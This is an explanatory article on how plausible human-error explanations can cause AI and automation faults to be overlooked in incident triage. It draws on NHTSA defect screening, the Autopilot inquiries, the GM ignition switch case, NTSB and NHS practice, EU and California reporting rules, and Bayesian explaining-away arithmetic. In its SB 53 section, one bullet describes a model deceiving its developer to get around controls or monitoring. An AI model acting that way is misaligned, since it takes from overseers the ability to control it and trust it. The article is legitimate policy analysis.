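# How plausible human-error explanations hide AI faults in incident triage

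## What incident triage is and where human error enters it

Incident triage is the early decision about which reported incidents an organisation investigates further and which it closes. The word comes from emergency medicine, where staff sort patients by urgency because they cannot treat everyone at once. Regulators, hospitals and companies that run AI systems similarly receive more reports than they can investigate, and most reports contain little detail.

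An AI incident, in the broad sense, is an event in which an AI system was in use and harm occurred or nearly occurred. Investigating one in depth requires obtaining logs and design information and testing how the system behaves, which can take years. Human error often seems to make that work unnecessary, because someone visibly made a mistake that looks sufficient to explain the harm, and the case can be closed.

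### One crash, from the road to the laboratory

In a hypothetical case, a car is travelling along a highway with its driver-assistance system switched on. The system steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must keep watching the road and take over when necessary. Engineers class such systems as Level 2; the more general term is supervised automation. The system does not brake for a maintenance truck stopped in the lane. The driver, who is reading a message on a phone, looks up too late, and the car hits the truck. The air bags deploy and the driver gets out with a sore wrist.

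Within the hour, a police officer has seen the phone and written down the driver's admission. The officer cannot see why the software did not brake. That information is in the car's memory and perhaps on the manufacturer's servers. Reading it takes equipment and usually the manufacturer's help, so it may never reach the written record.

In the United States, the manufacturer next decides whether it must report the crash. *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), issued by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, requires a company to report a Level 2 crash within five calendar days of learning about it if the system was engaged at any point between 30 seconds before the crash and its end, and if the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an air bag or involved a strike on a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable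 road user. Even an unverified news story or claim letter counts as notice. The invented crash qualifies because the air bags went off. The company would not have had to report the same software failure if the car had hit the truck too slowly to set off the air bags, or if the driver had looked up in time and swerved, because then there would have been no crash.

That last gap also exists outside road safety. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compared existing frameworks in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* and found that the AI Incident Database, a public collection, accepts near misses, while the EU AI Act's category of "serious incident" covers only harm that has happened.

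The driver could also complain to NHTSA directly. According to NHTSA's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020), more than 6,000 complaints arrive in an average month, and staff at the agency's Office of Defects Investigation screen the incoming material daily. They remove complaints unrelated to safety or vehicles, and safety problems that involve no potential vehicle defect. They can ask the owner or the manufacturer for more information. Investigators then collect photographs, insurance records and news reports on whatever looks like a real issue, and weigh the hazard's severity and frequency. When the Transportation Department's inspector general described the process (OIG, 2016), a Defects Assessment Panel decided whether to open an investigation.

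The panel normally considers a pattern of crashes rather than a single crash. The invented case would seldom be investigated on its own, but it would matter as one more crash in a group with a common fault. If a screener discards it, nobody notices that the group is smaller by one.

A formal investigation begins with a preliminary evaluation, in which the investigator asks the manufacturer for technical information and records of similar incidents, then analyses the reply. If questions remain, the agency moves to an engineering analysis, in which it can test vehicles and question rival manufacturers. This is the first stage at which anyone is likely to learn what the software did. Suppose the engineers find that it detected the truck but filtered it out as a roadside object, and that the car's only check on the driver's attention was a sensor that required just one hand on the wheel.

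In 2019 NHTSA received 75,267 complaints, judged that 32,482 needed further substantive review, and opened 37 new investigations. The agency discards fewer complaints than these figures suggest, because many complaints can concern one problem and manufacturers often recall vehicles after informal talks with the agency. NHTSA oversaw 966 recalls that year.

For most other AI systems, the stages are less settled. Sidhu and colleagues list standardising triage among the field's open problems. Access to information is also uneven. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that public databases depend on news stories and voluntary submissions, while developers and deployers can collect comprehensive data on their own systems. As a result, the people best placed to look for a fault in a system are often those who built it.

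### Four terms, tried on the crash

Human error is an action or omission by a user, driver, clinician, operator or bystander that someone judges to have contributed to an incident. The 1994 monograph *Behind Human Error* argues that calling someone's conduct an error requires a standard to judge it against, and warns that people judge the same decision more harshly once they know it ended badly. By the standard of the owner's manual, the driver with the phone plainly erred. The book also considers another standard, which is what similar people would have done in the same situation. Applying it here requires evidence of what drivers do after half an hour of faultless automatic steering. The driver's act was also deliberate, unlike a slip such as pressing the wrong pedal. In *The Human Contribution*, the psychologist James Reason attributes routine rule-breaking partly to surroundings that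 rarely punish it. A car that steers safely every time its driver glances away is a fair example.

The corresponding term for medical devices is "use error". *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), defines it as a user's action or inaction that differs from what the manufacturer expected, leads to a result the user did not expect, and does or could cause harm, where the result was "not caused solely by device failure". If a car were a medical device, the word "solely" means that reading the phone would count as use error even though the braking software also failed. On the FDA's web page about reporting, *Human Factors*, the outcome of a use error is instead "not due to malfunction of the device", although poor design may have led to the error. Someone who fills in a report by that wording has to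 choose between use error and malfunction, while the guidance allows both to apply.

The guidance also has a category of abnormal use, for intentional acts so reckless or contrary to the rules that no reasonable interface design could control them. Reading a phone belongs there only if no feasible check, such as a camera pointed at the driver's eyes, would have caught it. The person coding the report on the first day does not have that information about the design.

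An AI fault is a feature of the system's design, training, performance or interface that contributed to the incident, even if the system met its specification. The system's rejection of the truck may be such a fault. So may the sensor that accepted one hand as proof of attention, even if the manual warned that the system might miss stationary vehicles. American law treats vehicle defects similarly. NHTSA (2016) explained in an enforcement bulletin that a vehicle is defective if it suffers a significant number of failures in normal operation, including failures from reasonably foreseeable abuse by the owner. The agency can rely on the record of failures without an engineering explanation. Unlike a legal defect, which belongs to a class of vehicles or components, an AI fault can be present in a single crash.

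Foreseeable misuse is wrong use that a designer could have expected. The EU AI Act's definitions, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, apply the term to use outside a system's intended purpose that "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour". An example is a driver reading a phone in a car that drives itself well most of the time. The driver did wrong, but the designer had reason to plan for it.

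### Why both can be true

In the invented crash, the system failed to brake while the driver was distracted by a phone. Braking would have prevented the crash, and an attentive driver probably would have too. Supervised automation is designed with the human as the backup, so any crash that an attentive driver could have avoided will involve a human lapse, whatever the software did.

NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) covers sixteen crashes into emergency and road maintenance vehicles, examined as part of the agency's inquiry into Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system. Where video existed, the scene ahead would have been visible for an average of eight seconds. In the eleven crashes with detailed data, no driver took evasive action between two and five seconds before impact. Yet all eleven drivers had their hands on the wheel, and in nine cases the car gave no alert about the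 driver's attention until the last minute before the collision. The drivers passed the car's attention check but failed to react to something in plain view. NHTSA concluded that driver misuse "does not necessarily preclude a system defect", particularly where the design makes the behaviour foreseeable.

The agency closed the inquiry nearly two years later. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) covers 956 crashes. Investigators set aside 489 because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use or the crash was otherwise unrelated. Of the remaining 467, 211 were frontal collisions that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or make less severe. NHTSA still found that Autopilot's controls on driver engagement were too weak for what the system allowed drivers to do, and that this mismatch "led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes".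 By then, Tesla had recalled every vehicle equipped with Autopilot. The finding concerns a design across a fleet, so it does not establish a system fault in each of the 211 crashes, and one inquiry cannot show how often driver error and a system fault occur together.

### Blame, cause and priority

Incident reports often mix up three questions that need separate answers. Blame concerns whether someone failed in a duty and should answer for it. A court could hold the invented driver entirely liable even if the software also failed. Cause concerns which conditions produced the event, and there are usually several. Priority for investigation concerns where an engineer would learn the most from the next month of work. Since everyone already knows that phones distract drivers, the engineer would learn more by finding out why the software dismissed a truck and how many other cars would do the same.

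The answers can still affect one another. If the driver's lapse makes a system fault less probable, that is a legitimate reason to look elsewhere, though how much less probable depends on the case. But "there is nothing to investigate" does not follow from "the driver is to blame". Investigators often make an inference like this. Rasmussen, a Danish industrial safety researcher, observed that accident analyses typically identify the root cause as an error by the person closest to the events, such as a pilot, process operator or train driver.

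Report forms can make it easier to merge different meanings of "human error". Sidhu and colleagues describe an OECD framework that combines questions about direct and contributing causes with categories such as human error, overreliance and intentional misuse. A reporter who ticks "human error" may mean that the person was culpable, that their act was one cause among several, or that the matter is closed. The framework also lets reporters describe failures in the data, the model or the system. In the European Commission's template, reporters instead start by describing what went wrong with the system.

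Closing a case is also only a decision about priority. NHTSA opened its first Autopilot inquiry after a fatal crash in May 2016. It closed the inquiry because it had identified no defect trend, but said that closing it was not a finding that no defect existed.

### Where the explanation can end scrutiny

A human-error explanation can stop a case at four points.

1. Nobody reports the event. A driver who feels guilty has little reason to, and a company below the legal threshold has no duty to. Automatic detection fills only part of the gap: in one analysis of generative AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of production incidents.
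2. Someone codes the event as user error. The FDA notes that reporters often leave out details that would help identify the contributing factors, so the code may be most of what the next reader has.
3. A screener removes it. NHTSA's example of a safety problem without a potential vehicle defect is a bad road surface. A screener could put a driver on a phone in the same class, though the agency's own position on foreseeable abuse is a reason not to.
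4. The inquiry opens, finds the error and stops. Every investigator works with some stop rule, explicit or tacit, for deciding that enough causes have turned up. *Behind Human Error* argues that the label "human error" is not an adequate one, and that an erroneous action should be where an investigation starts.

Inquiries have to stop somewhere, which is the obvious objection to the book. NHTSA's defects office had a little over 90 employees in 2020, and if they ran track tests for every crash involving a distracted driver, they would have no time for other work.

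### The claim and its rival

The suspicion that human-error explanations hide AI faults can be tested by comparing incidents of similar severity, with similar information available at the start. If the suspicion is right, incidents with a visible human error get a deep investigation less often, and investigators who examined a random sample of the closed ones in depth would find AI faults nearly as often as in comparable incidents without a visible error. Equal rates of investigation would refute it, as would a random audit that mostly found nothing wrong with the systems.

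The rival claim is that triage closes such cases because the human-error explanation is usually correct. Both claims predict the same difference in rates of investigation, so counting closed cases cannot show which is right. They differ only in what they predict an audit of the closed cases would find.

Evidence supports human-error explanations. In its 2022 Autopilot review, NHTSA examined 191 crashes and removed 85 because outside factors explained them or the information was too poor. In about half of the remaining 106, the primary factor was that the driver did not respond adequately. In about another quarter, it was that the system was used in conditions the owner's manual warned about. A triage officer who guessed "driver" each time would have been right about the primary factor in most of the 106 crashes. The same review led NHTSA to deepen its investigation, which ended with the findings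 against Autopilot's controls.

Much therefore depends on what "correct" means. If it means only that the driver contributed, the rival is right about nearly every such crash and the claim is unaffected. If it means that no feature of the system contributed, the Autopilot cases count against the rival. The definition of an AI fault can also be widened until it includes any crash that better software might have prevented. Before opening the files, auditors would have to decide how large a contribution qualifies and which alternative designs were feasible at the time.

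## How agencies choose which incidents to investigate

A driver's mistake can make NHTSA less likely to investigate a crash in depth, even though the agency's written procedure contains no instruction to pass over a crash for that reason. The mistake can affect the judgments staff have to make about which complaints describe the same fault, how dangerous that fault is and whether a typical driver would have noticed it.

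### Frequency, severity and the driver's chance to notice

When screeners find complaints that seem to share a cause, the agency treats them as one issue, and an investigator scores it on a risk matrix. In the generic version NHTSA has published, frequency runs from level 1 to 5 and reflects the rate of incidents over a set period. Severity combines the likely injury with how easily people in the car would notice the fault. Colors show the priority, from red for the highest to green for the lowest.

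| Would a typical driver notice the fault? | Likely injury | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor chance or none | Severe or fatal | Yellow | Red | Red | Red | Red |
| Poor chance or none | Moderate | Green | Yellow | Red | Red | Red |
| Good or reasonable chance | Severe or fatal | Green | Green | Yellow | Red | Red |
| Good or reasonable chance | Moderate | Green | Green | Green | Yellow | Red |
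| Not considered | Minor | Green | Green | Green | Green | Yellow |

At frequency level 2, a potentially fatal fault is red if drivers would miss it and green if they would notice it. This works for a brake that squeals for weeks before it fails, because the owner has time to visit a garage. Supervised automation is harder to rate. The signs that count include warning lights, odd noises and anomalies in the vehicle's performance. A car that keeps its speed while approaching a parked truck arguably gives a sign to a driver who is watching. An investigator who accepted that as reasonable detectability would rate the fault as less serious by assuming that drivers watch, which the crashes give reason to doubt. Another investigator could reply that the software doesn't alert the driver when it disregards the truck. The test concerns a typical driver, so the fact that one driver was using a phone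 is no reason to change the score.

Human-error explanations can have more effect when agencies judge how often a problem occurs. Agencies count incidents together only if they appear to share a fault and similar conditions leading to it. If staff attribute one crash to phone use, another to fatigue and a third to a misjudged bend, they may never see that all three belong to the same issue.

How easily people can detect a defect can affect whether an agency keeps investigating it. NHTSA investigated seat belts that stayed slack in some 2014 and 2015 Jeep and Dodge vehicles because a guide had cracked. *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023), an audit by the inspector general of NHTSA's parent department, the Department of Transportation, reports that NHTSA closed the case partly because people could detect the problem. The failure rate was also falling,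 and nobody had reported an injury.

The strongest issues go to a weekly meeting of the defects office's leaders, and the office's director decides whether to open a preliminary evaluation. The target for finishing one is 120 days, compared with a year for an engineering analysis. Most engineering analyses begin as preliminary evaluations. *Open for Business*, a review by the law firm Sidley, counted four engineering analyses that NHTSA opened over nine months of the second Trump administration, three of them escalated from preliminary evaluations.

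The agency opens a recall query when it suspects that a company's recall covered too few vehicles or did not fix the problem. In a query still open in November 2026, NHTSA (2026) is examining Waymo's self-driving cars, which had passed stopped school buses whose red lights were flashing. Waymo had recalled the software in December 2025. Blaming human error is unlikely to close such a case, because the company has already acknowledged a defect and the car drives itself.

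Members of the public can also petition NHTSA for a defect investigation, which gives a driver whom everyone blames a way to contest a decision not to investigate. The agency must grant or deny a petition within 120 days and publish its reasons for any denial, but it took 695 days to deny one it received in April 2018.

### One screener and 330 complaints a day

Much of the triage happens before anyone fills in a matrix. DOT OIG's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015) examined that stage at NHTSA. At the time, one employee did the initial screening of every consumer complaint. NHTSA received nearly 78,000 complaints in 2014, or roughly 330 per working day. The screener spent about half of each day on other duties, which left about 44 seconds per complaint in an eight-hour day. The screener forwarded around 10% to eight advanced screeners, and the agency had no assurance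 that anyone would look at the other 90% again.

The screener estimated that half to three-quarters of the complaints named the wrong part of the vehicle, and that about a quarter had too little information to tell whether there was a safety concern. A driver's admission of a mistake may be the clearest statement in a short, vague complaint, but the auditors did not report that the screener discarded complaints because of such admissions. The screener worked from experience and informal guidance, gave priority to sudden events with little warning, and automatically forwarded most complaints about air bags that had not deployed.

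Advanced screeners then had to persuade their superiors to investigate. The head of their division wanted a proposal to show a high rate of complaints, a severe hazard and a defective component or root cause. NHTSA's lawyers thought the agency could force a recall if the hazard was severe and either of the other two conditions was met. The director of the defects office also did not think a root cause was necessary. The division head's stricter standard makes it particularly hard to get a case investigated when there is a visible human error, because the screener has to find a mechanical or software cause, usually without the manufacturer's data, when the file already contains a cause that seems sufficient.

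Staff also preferred issues likely to end in a recall. About 70% of the investigations from 2011 and 2012 ended in one, and one division chief feared that repeatedly investigating without getting a recall would damage the office's credibility with manufacturers. A screener described using a "gut feeling" to judge whether the office would want to pursue an issue. In 2013 the office declined 32 of 56 proposals on light vehicles and had no documented justification for 18 of those 32. The files therefore don't show how often it declined a proposal because of human error explanations.

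### The General Motors ignition switch

In some General Motors cars, the ignition switch turned too easily. A knee brushing the key ring could move the switch from "run" to "accessory", which shut off the engine and disabled the power steering, power brakes and air bags. GM began recalling the cars in February 2014 and eventually recalled 8.7 million vehicles in the United States. By June 2015, its compensation fund had approved 114 death claims and 229 injury claims. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had been receiving information about the defect since 2003.

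Some owners complained of stalling and others of air bags that had not deployed, and the people who coded the reports split them into more categories. GM filed one stalling report under engine cooling, another under electrical faults, and a relevant service bulletin under steering. NHTSA's contractors coded a 2003 complaint about a driver's knee hitting the keys partly as a headlight switch problem.

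By 2007, NHTSA had a Wisconsin state trooper's report that linked the ignition switch to an air bag failure. The trooper had investigated a fatal crash in a 2005 Chevrolet Cobalt and concluded that the ignition appeared to have been in the accessory position when the car hit some trees, which prevented the air bags from deploying. The trooper had also found five complaints about the switch on NHTSA's website. GM sent the agency the trooper's report but coded the crash as involving none of the components on the official list. Two NHTSA employees reviewed the file, and neither recorded the trooper's conclusion. One of them, an air bag investigator, noted the position of the switch but blamed the air bag failure on the long delay between the first and last impacts. NHTSA's special crash investigators, who examine selected crashes in depth, also named the switch as a possible cause. They told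 the auditors they had sent their report to the defects office in April 2007. The defects office said its staff had not reviewed it.

That September, a screener proposed an investigation into air bags in the Cobalt and the Saturn Ion, citing 29 crashes, 11 injuries and 4 deaths. A panel considered the proposal in November, and the office declined it without recording why. Staff later told the auditors that the panel had believed the air bags did not deploy because the drivers were not wearing seat belts and the cars had left the road. An air bag investigator had also argued that the two models drew complaints at about the same rate as comparable cars.

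The first explanation concerns the drivers' conduct, and the second concerns the circumstances of the crash. The second had some basis, since manufacturers program air bags to stay shut when a car hits potholes or rough ground. But the staff acknowledged that the decision rested on a flawed understanding of how air bags work. The decision also overlooked the possibility that the switch may have helped send the cars off the road by cutting power to the steering and brakes. One owner reported in 2012 that a Chevrolet HHR had lost power on a ramp and that the driver had then lost control and hit the kerb. When the fault helps cause a car to leave the road, the car's leaving the road is not a reason to rule the fault out.

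Based on its explanation, the panel asked staff to watch for air bags that failed in crashes on the road, where it would have expected them to deploy. Anyone following that instruction would have ignored further crashes like the one in Wisconsin. A senior official who had not attended the panel's meeting wanted to "jump on" the issue because people had died. The screener assigned to monitor it left in 2008, and nobody took over.

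The agency had other chances to investigate. The special crash investigators examined another fatal Cobalt crash in 2009, again with the switch in the accessory position. Two members of the defects office reviewed the findings in 2010 but reported nothing, one because screening was not part of the job and the other because air bags were outside that screener's specialty. The second reviewer did not remember the report. A screener considered reviving the 2007 proposal but dropped the idea because the complaint rate was falling. In a 2011 comparison of 22 vehicles with possible air bag problems, the Cobalt ranked second for injury incidents and fourth for fatal ones. In 2012 and 2013, GM sent 13 reports that may have concerned the defect, but staff read only one before the recall, mostly because their software could not process GM's new file format. From 2013 until the recall, the initial screener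 forwarded 3% of complaints about the affected cars, compared with the usual 10%.

Accepting the human explanation was therefore one failure among many. Most of the others had ordinary causes, such as untrained staff, an unfilled post and the file format. The comparison with similar cars would have counted against an investigation even if every driver had worn a seat belt. The evidence for the panel's reasoning comes from what staff remembered years later, and the auditors did not examine whether GM had disclosed everything it knew. The case shows that experts accepted a human explanation while their own files contained the evidence against it, but not that they would have opened an investigation without that explanation.

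### After the reforms

NHTSA accepted all 17 of the inspector general's recommendations. It also promised to bring its special crash investigators to every panel meeting and to consider "possible defect theories that do not fit with previously-held assumptions", which would have helped in 2007. In a February 2016 follow-up audit, however, the inspector general found that the defects office had written a training plan but had not carried it out.

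The office began restructuring in 2016, and its investigative and supporting divisions grew from 54 employees to 88 by 2021. The number of investigations hardly changed. The office opened an average of 18 preliminary evaluations and 5 engineering analyses a year from 2015 to 2017, and 17 and 4 a year from 2018 to 2021. NHTSA attributes this to manufacturers now recalling more vehicles before an investigation becomes necessary.

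The new scoring system depends on staff using it. When DOT OIG checked 182 issues under review in September 2021, 74 had no prioritisation score. The office defines a red issue as one that needs investigative action, but its procedure did not require anyone to open an investigation. After the auditors had followed ten of the highest-priority issues for more than eight months, five were still under review without an investigation, and three of those five were red. Cases that were opened also moved slowly. Preliminary evaluations in the auditors' 2018–2019 sample had been open for an average of 617 days, about five times the target.

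One informal practice favoured investigating automation. Officials told the auditors that an issue could count as "high interest" if it attracted media attention or involved driver assistance. Investigators had to refer such issues upwards whatever their matrix score. In one division, more than half the issues opened between October 2021 and April 2022 concerned a single manufacturer whose vehicles had driver-assistance systems. A crash with a distracted driver may therefore be more likely to receive scrutiny if the car was steering itself, at least while the technology is new enough to attract attention. But "high interest" had no written definition, so whether a crash gets this advantage depends on who screens it and what is in the news.

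FreightWaves' *OIG report flags ongoing safety challenges for DOT in highway safety* describes a July 2025 audit of the special crash investigation programme, whose investigators had earlier spotted the ignition switch. The audit faulted the programme's procedures and left three recommendations open.

### An agency that picks its crashes

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which is independent of the Department of Transportation, investigates accidents and recommends safety improvements. *NTSB Investigative Process for Crashes Involving Highly Automated Systems*, by Poland and Bruce, explains that the NTSB must investigate every civil aviation accident but only significant accidents in other forms of transport. Under the law, as reproduced by OpenJurist, it investigates the road accidents "the Board selects".

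With about 30 people to investigate road crashes, the Board selects very few. According to *NTSB* (Simon, 2021), Rob Molloy, then head of its highway office, said staff ask whether public interest is high and the Board could help restore confidence, whether the crash may involve a new safety issue, whether the Board could make a difference or bring a unique perspective, and whether it has the resources. None of these questions excludes a crash because the driver made a mistake, and the question about new safety issues may favor crashes in which the driver was relying on automation. The Board learns little from a crash in which the driver of an ordinary car was looking at a phone, but if the car was steering itself, the crash raises questions about its design. NTSB's *Office of Highway Safety* lists automated vehicles among the technologies whose crashes it investigates, and the Board has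 examined two fatal crashes in which Ford cars in hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles.

Molloy also objected to the claim that human error causes 94% of crashes, saying that "this myth can get in the way of finding solutions". The Board's method reflects that view. In each crash it investigates, specialists examine the people, the vehicle, the road, the survival of those involved and, where relevant, the transport company's operations. They inspect the vehicle even if they find that the driver was drunk or distracted. Under NHTSA's process, someone must usually suspect a problem with the vehicle before it is inspected.

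The Board is unlikely to choose a crash that injures nobody and attracts no coverage, whatever the software did. Molloy told Heavy Duty Trucking that the Board sometimes picks a crash because it would show the benefits of an improvement the Board already wants. That is a reasonable way to campaign for safety, but it makes the Board's cases a poor guide to how often human error and a system fault occur together.

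### Selecting for learning in English hospitals

Under the English health service's 2015 Serious Incident Framework, hospitals and other providers had to investigate events that met its definition of a serious incident, which depended largely on how badly the patient had been harmed. NHS England published a replacement, the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework, in August 2022 and expected organisations to move to it by autumn 2023.

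The new framework has no separate class of serious incidents. Each organisation studies its own incident records, consults staff and patients, and writes a plan for which kinds of incident it will investigate in depth. It chooses mainly by how much it could learn. Other incidents may get a lighter response, such as a structured discussion among the staff involved. Where the contributing factors are already well understood, the organisation can work on improvements instead. Organisations must still investigate some incidents, including deaths that were more likely than not due to problems in care. Investigators look at how work, equipment and surroundings contributed, and leave blame and liability to other processes.

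In principle, this makes a clinician's error a poor reason to close a case. For example, a doctor might accept a wrong dose from a prescribing system, and a pharmacist might catch it before it harms the patient. A severity rule would give the case low priority, but a learning rule would favour it if the error might recur wherever the software is used. However, a hospital that regards prescribing errors as familiar could apply the exception for well-understood problems without checking whether the software had introduced a new way to make them.

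Adoption of the framework is not evidence that hospitals now find more faults in equipment or software. To find out whether they do, evaluators would need to compare the faults found in similar incidents under the old and new rules, and investigate some of the incidents that hospitals chose not to pursue.

### What the AI laws require companies to report

The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 determine which incidents an authority hears about, before it chooses which to investigate. Sidhu and colleagues set out both laws' definitions and deadlines.

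Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, usually the companies that developed them, to report serious incidents. High-risk systems include some used in areas such as employment and education. An incident is serious if the system directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers have 2 days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report other serious incidents. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems, so when a particular provider must start reporting depends on the final terms of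 that change.

The definition includes harm that a system causes indirectly, so an incident still counts if an official wrongly refuses someone a benefit because the system gave bad advice. But the duty to report depends on a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and the provider is the first to assess this. If the provider sees that a user was careless, it may conclude that its system was not a cause. The Act has no exemption for user error, but an authority that receives no report may never have the chance to question that conclusion.

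SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Its "critical safety incidents" fall into four groups:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury;
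- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

The developer has 15 days to notify California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition. An earlier version set far higher thresholds, such as death or serious injury to at least 100 people.

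A developer must report an incident in any of the four groups even if an employee's mistake caused it. If a worker leaves a server unprotected and thieves take the weights, the developer must report the theft once it results in injury. The fourth group doesn't require an injury, so it can include a near miss that Article 73 would leave out. Most everyday failures fall outside SB 53 because the harm is too small.

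Human involvement matters in one part of the California law. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes large-scale harm from a model that carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. If an employee was supervising the model and failed to stop it, the developer could argue that this part of the definition does not apply. The employee's lapse would then help keep the incident out of the second group, although the developer might still have to report it as a loss of control.

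## When a human error should lower suspicion of the system

Finding that a person made a mistake can be a good reason to suspect an AI system less. Khemlani and Oppenheimer (2010), in *When One Model Casts Doubt on Another*, describe a homeowner who sees wet grass in the morning and assumes the new sprinklers worked, then reads that it rained overnight and becomes less sure. The rain accounts for the wet grass without the sprinklers, even though it doesn't stop them from working. The computer scientist Judea Pearl called this explaining away.

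Learning that a driver was holding a phone can lower suspicion of the car's software. How far suspicion should fall depends on how the driver's error and a possible software fault are related, and in some cases it should not fall at all.

### Two independent causes

Suppose an AI fault is present on 10% of trips and a human error on 30%, independently of each other. Either alone causes a crash with probability 0.2. When both are present, each has a separate 0.2 chance of causing a crash, so the probability is 0.36 (1 − 0.8 × 0.8). Trips with neither never end in a crash. Real rates are far lower, but these numbers make the arithmetic easy to follow over 10,000 trips.

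| Present on the trip | Trips | Chance of a crash | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault and human error | 300 | 0.36 | 108 |
| Fault only | 700 | 0.2 | 140 |
| Human error only | 2,700 | 0.2 | 540 |
| Neither | 6,300 | 0 | 0 |
| All trips | 10,000 | | 788 |

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a fault once a crash has happened:

P(fault | crash) = P(crash | fault) × P(fault) / P(crash)

Of the 1,000 trips with a fault, 248 end in a crash, so P(crash | fault) is 0.248. P(fault | crash) is therefore 0.248 × 0.1 / 0.0788, or 31%, about three times the 10% probability before taking the crash into account.

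Now an officer finds that the driver made an error. That rules out the 140 crashes with a fault but no human error and leaves 648, of which 108 involve a fault. The probability of a fault is now 108 / 648, or 17%. Suspicion has nearly halved, but it is still above the original 10%, because a trip with a human error is more likely to end in a crash if there is also a fault (0.36 against 0.2).

If the error had been certain to cause a crash whatever the software did, suspicion of the software would have returned to exactly 10%. When the human error and the software fault are independent, suspicion can fall below 10% only if the fault makes a crash less likely, for instance by making the car brake too readily. A human error can therefore cancel the suspicion that the crash raised, but it is not normally evidence that the system was working better than usual.

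The 17% is the probability that a fault was present, which is higher than the probability that it contributed. On the 300 trips with both a fault and a human error, the fault had a 0.2 chance of causing a crash by itself, so it would have caused about 60 crashes. By that measure, the fault contributed to 60 of the 648 crashes with a human error, or about 9%. Someone defending quick closure could fairly prefer this figure.

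Explaining away depends on the two causes being substitutes. *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning* (Henrion and Druzdzel, 2013) gives an exact test for independent causes, which compares two products. The first is the chance of the effect with both causes times its chance with neither. The second is its chance with only one cause times its chance with only the other. If the first product is smaller, finding one cause lowers the probability of the other. If it is larger, finding one cause raises that probability, and if the products are equal, the probability doesn't change. In the example, the products are 0 and 0.04, so finding one cause lowers suspicion of the other.

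Their example of the reverse is a fire, which needs both flammable material and an ignition source. If someone sees smoke and then finds the flammable material, an ignition source becomes more likely. Some crashes are like this. Suppose a system fault alone or a human error alone causes a crash with probability 0.05, both together with probability 0.36, and other causes with probability 0.01. The probability of a system fault is then 42% after a crash and 44% after the officer finds the human error.

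### When the system provokes the error

The first calculation assumed that drivers make errors equally often whether or not the system has a fault. That assumption fails if the fault makes errors more likely, as when an attention check is so weak that drivers learn they can look away. In the second calculation, human error occurs on 80% of trips with a fault and 30% of trips without one, and the crash probabilities stay the same.

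Of the 1,000 trips with a fault, 800 now include a human error and produce 288 crashes. The other 200 produce 40. Trips without a fault still produce 540 crashes, all with a human error. That makes 868 crashes, 328 of them with a fault, so the probability of a fault after a crash is 38%. Once the officer finds a human error, 828 crashes remain, 288 of them with a fault, and the probability falls to 35%.

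Finding the error now lowers suspicion by only three percentage points because the error is also evidence of the fault. Across all trips, including those without a crash, learning that the driver made an error raises the probability of a fault from 10% to 23% (800 of 3,500 trips), which almost cancels the explaining away.

An officer who records only that the driver looked away cannot tell which of the two calculations applies. To find out, the officer could do what the software engineer Lorin Hochstein suggests on the blog Surfing Complexity, which is to drop the idea of human error altogether and ask what in the person's history and surroundings made the action look like the best choice at the time. If part of the answer is that the car had driven itself perfectly for half an hour, the causes are not independent.

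### When the person is the backup

Now suppose an attentive person always catches the system's failures, as human supervisors of automation are meant to. The 200 trips with a fault and no human error then produce no crashes instead of 40, and nothing else changes. There are 828 crashes, 288 of them with a fault, so the probability that a crash involved a fault is 35%.

Every one of those crashes includes a human error, so finding the error rules out none of them, and the probability stays at 288 / 828, or 35%. The officer could have predicted the error before opening the file, so it gives no information about the system. If the fault doesn't provoke errors, finding one is still uninformative, and the probability is 17% before and after.

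| Assumption | Fault probability after a crash | After finding a human error | Crashes with a fault that also have a human error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent causes | 31% | 17% | 44% |
| Fault provokes error | 38% | 35% | 88% |
| Attentive person always catches the fault | 35% | 35% | 100% |

The last column is the share of fault-related crashes that an agency would miss if it closed every case that involved a human error. A high rate of driver error among crashes, such as the often repeated 94%, is weak evidence that vehicles are sound. In the third case, every crash involves a driver error, and more than a third still involve a fault.

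The third case may still understate the probability of a fault. It assumes that a human error alone causes a crash with probability 0.2, as it might in an ordinary car. But when a car is steering and braking properly by itself, a driver who looks away for a few seconds usually won't crash. If the probability is 0.02 instead, errors alone cause 54 crashes rather than 540, and the probability of a fault rises to 84% (288 of 342). Finding the driver's phone would still not change that figure. However, attentive drivers sometimes miss things or react too late, so real crashes probably fall between the second and third cases.

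### How much discounting is justified

Psychologists studied this kind of inference before computer scientists formalised it. In the early 1970s, Harold Kelley described the discounting principle, that people give less weight to one cause of an event when another plausible cause is present. Kelley thought that people have schemas, or general impressions, of how causes combine. When they believe that several causes could each produce an event, they see nothing left to explain once they know one of them was present.

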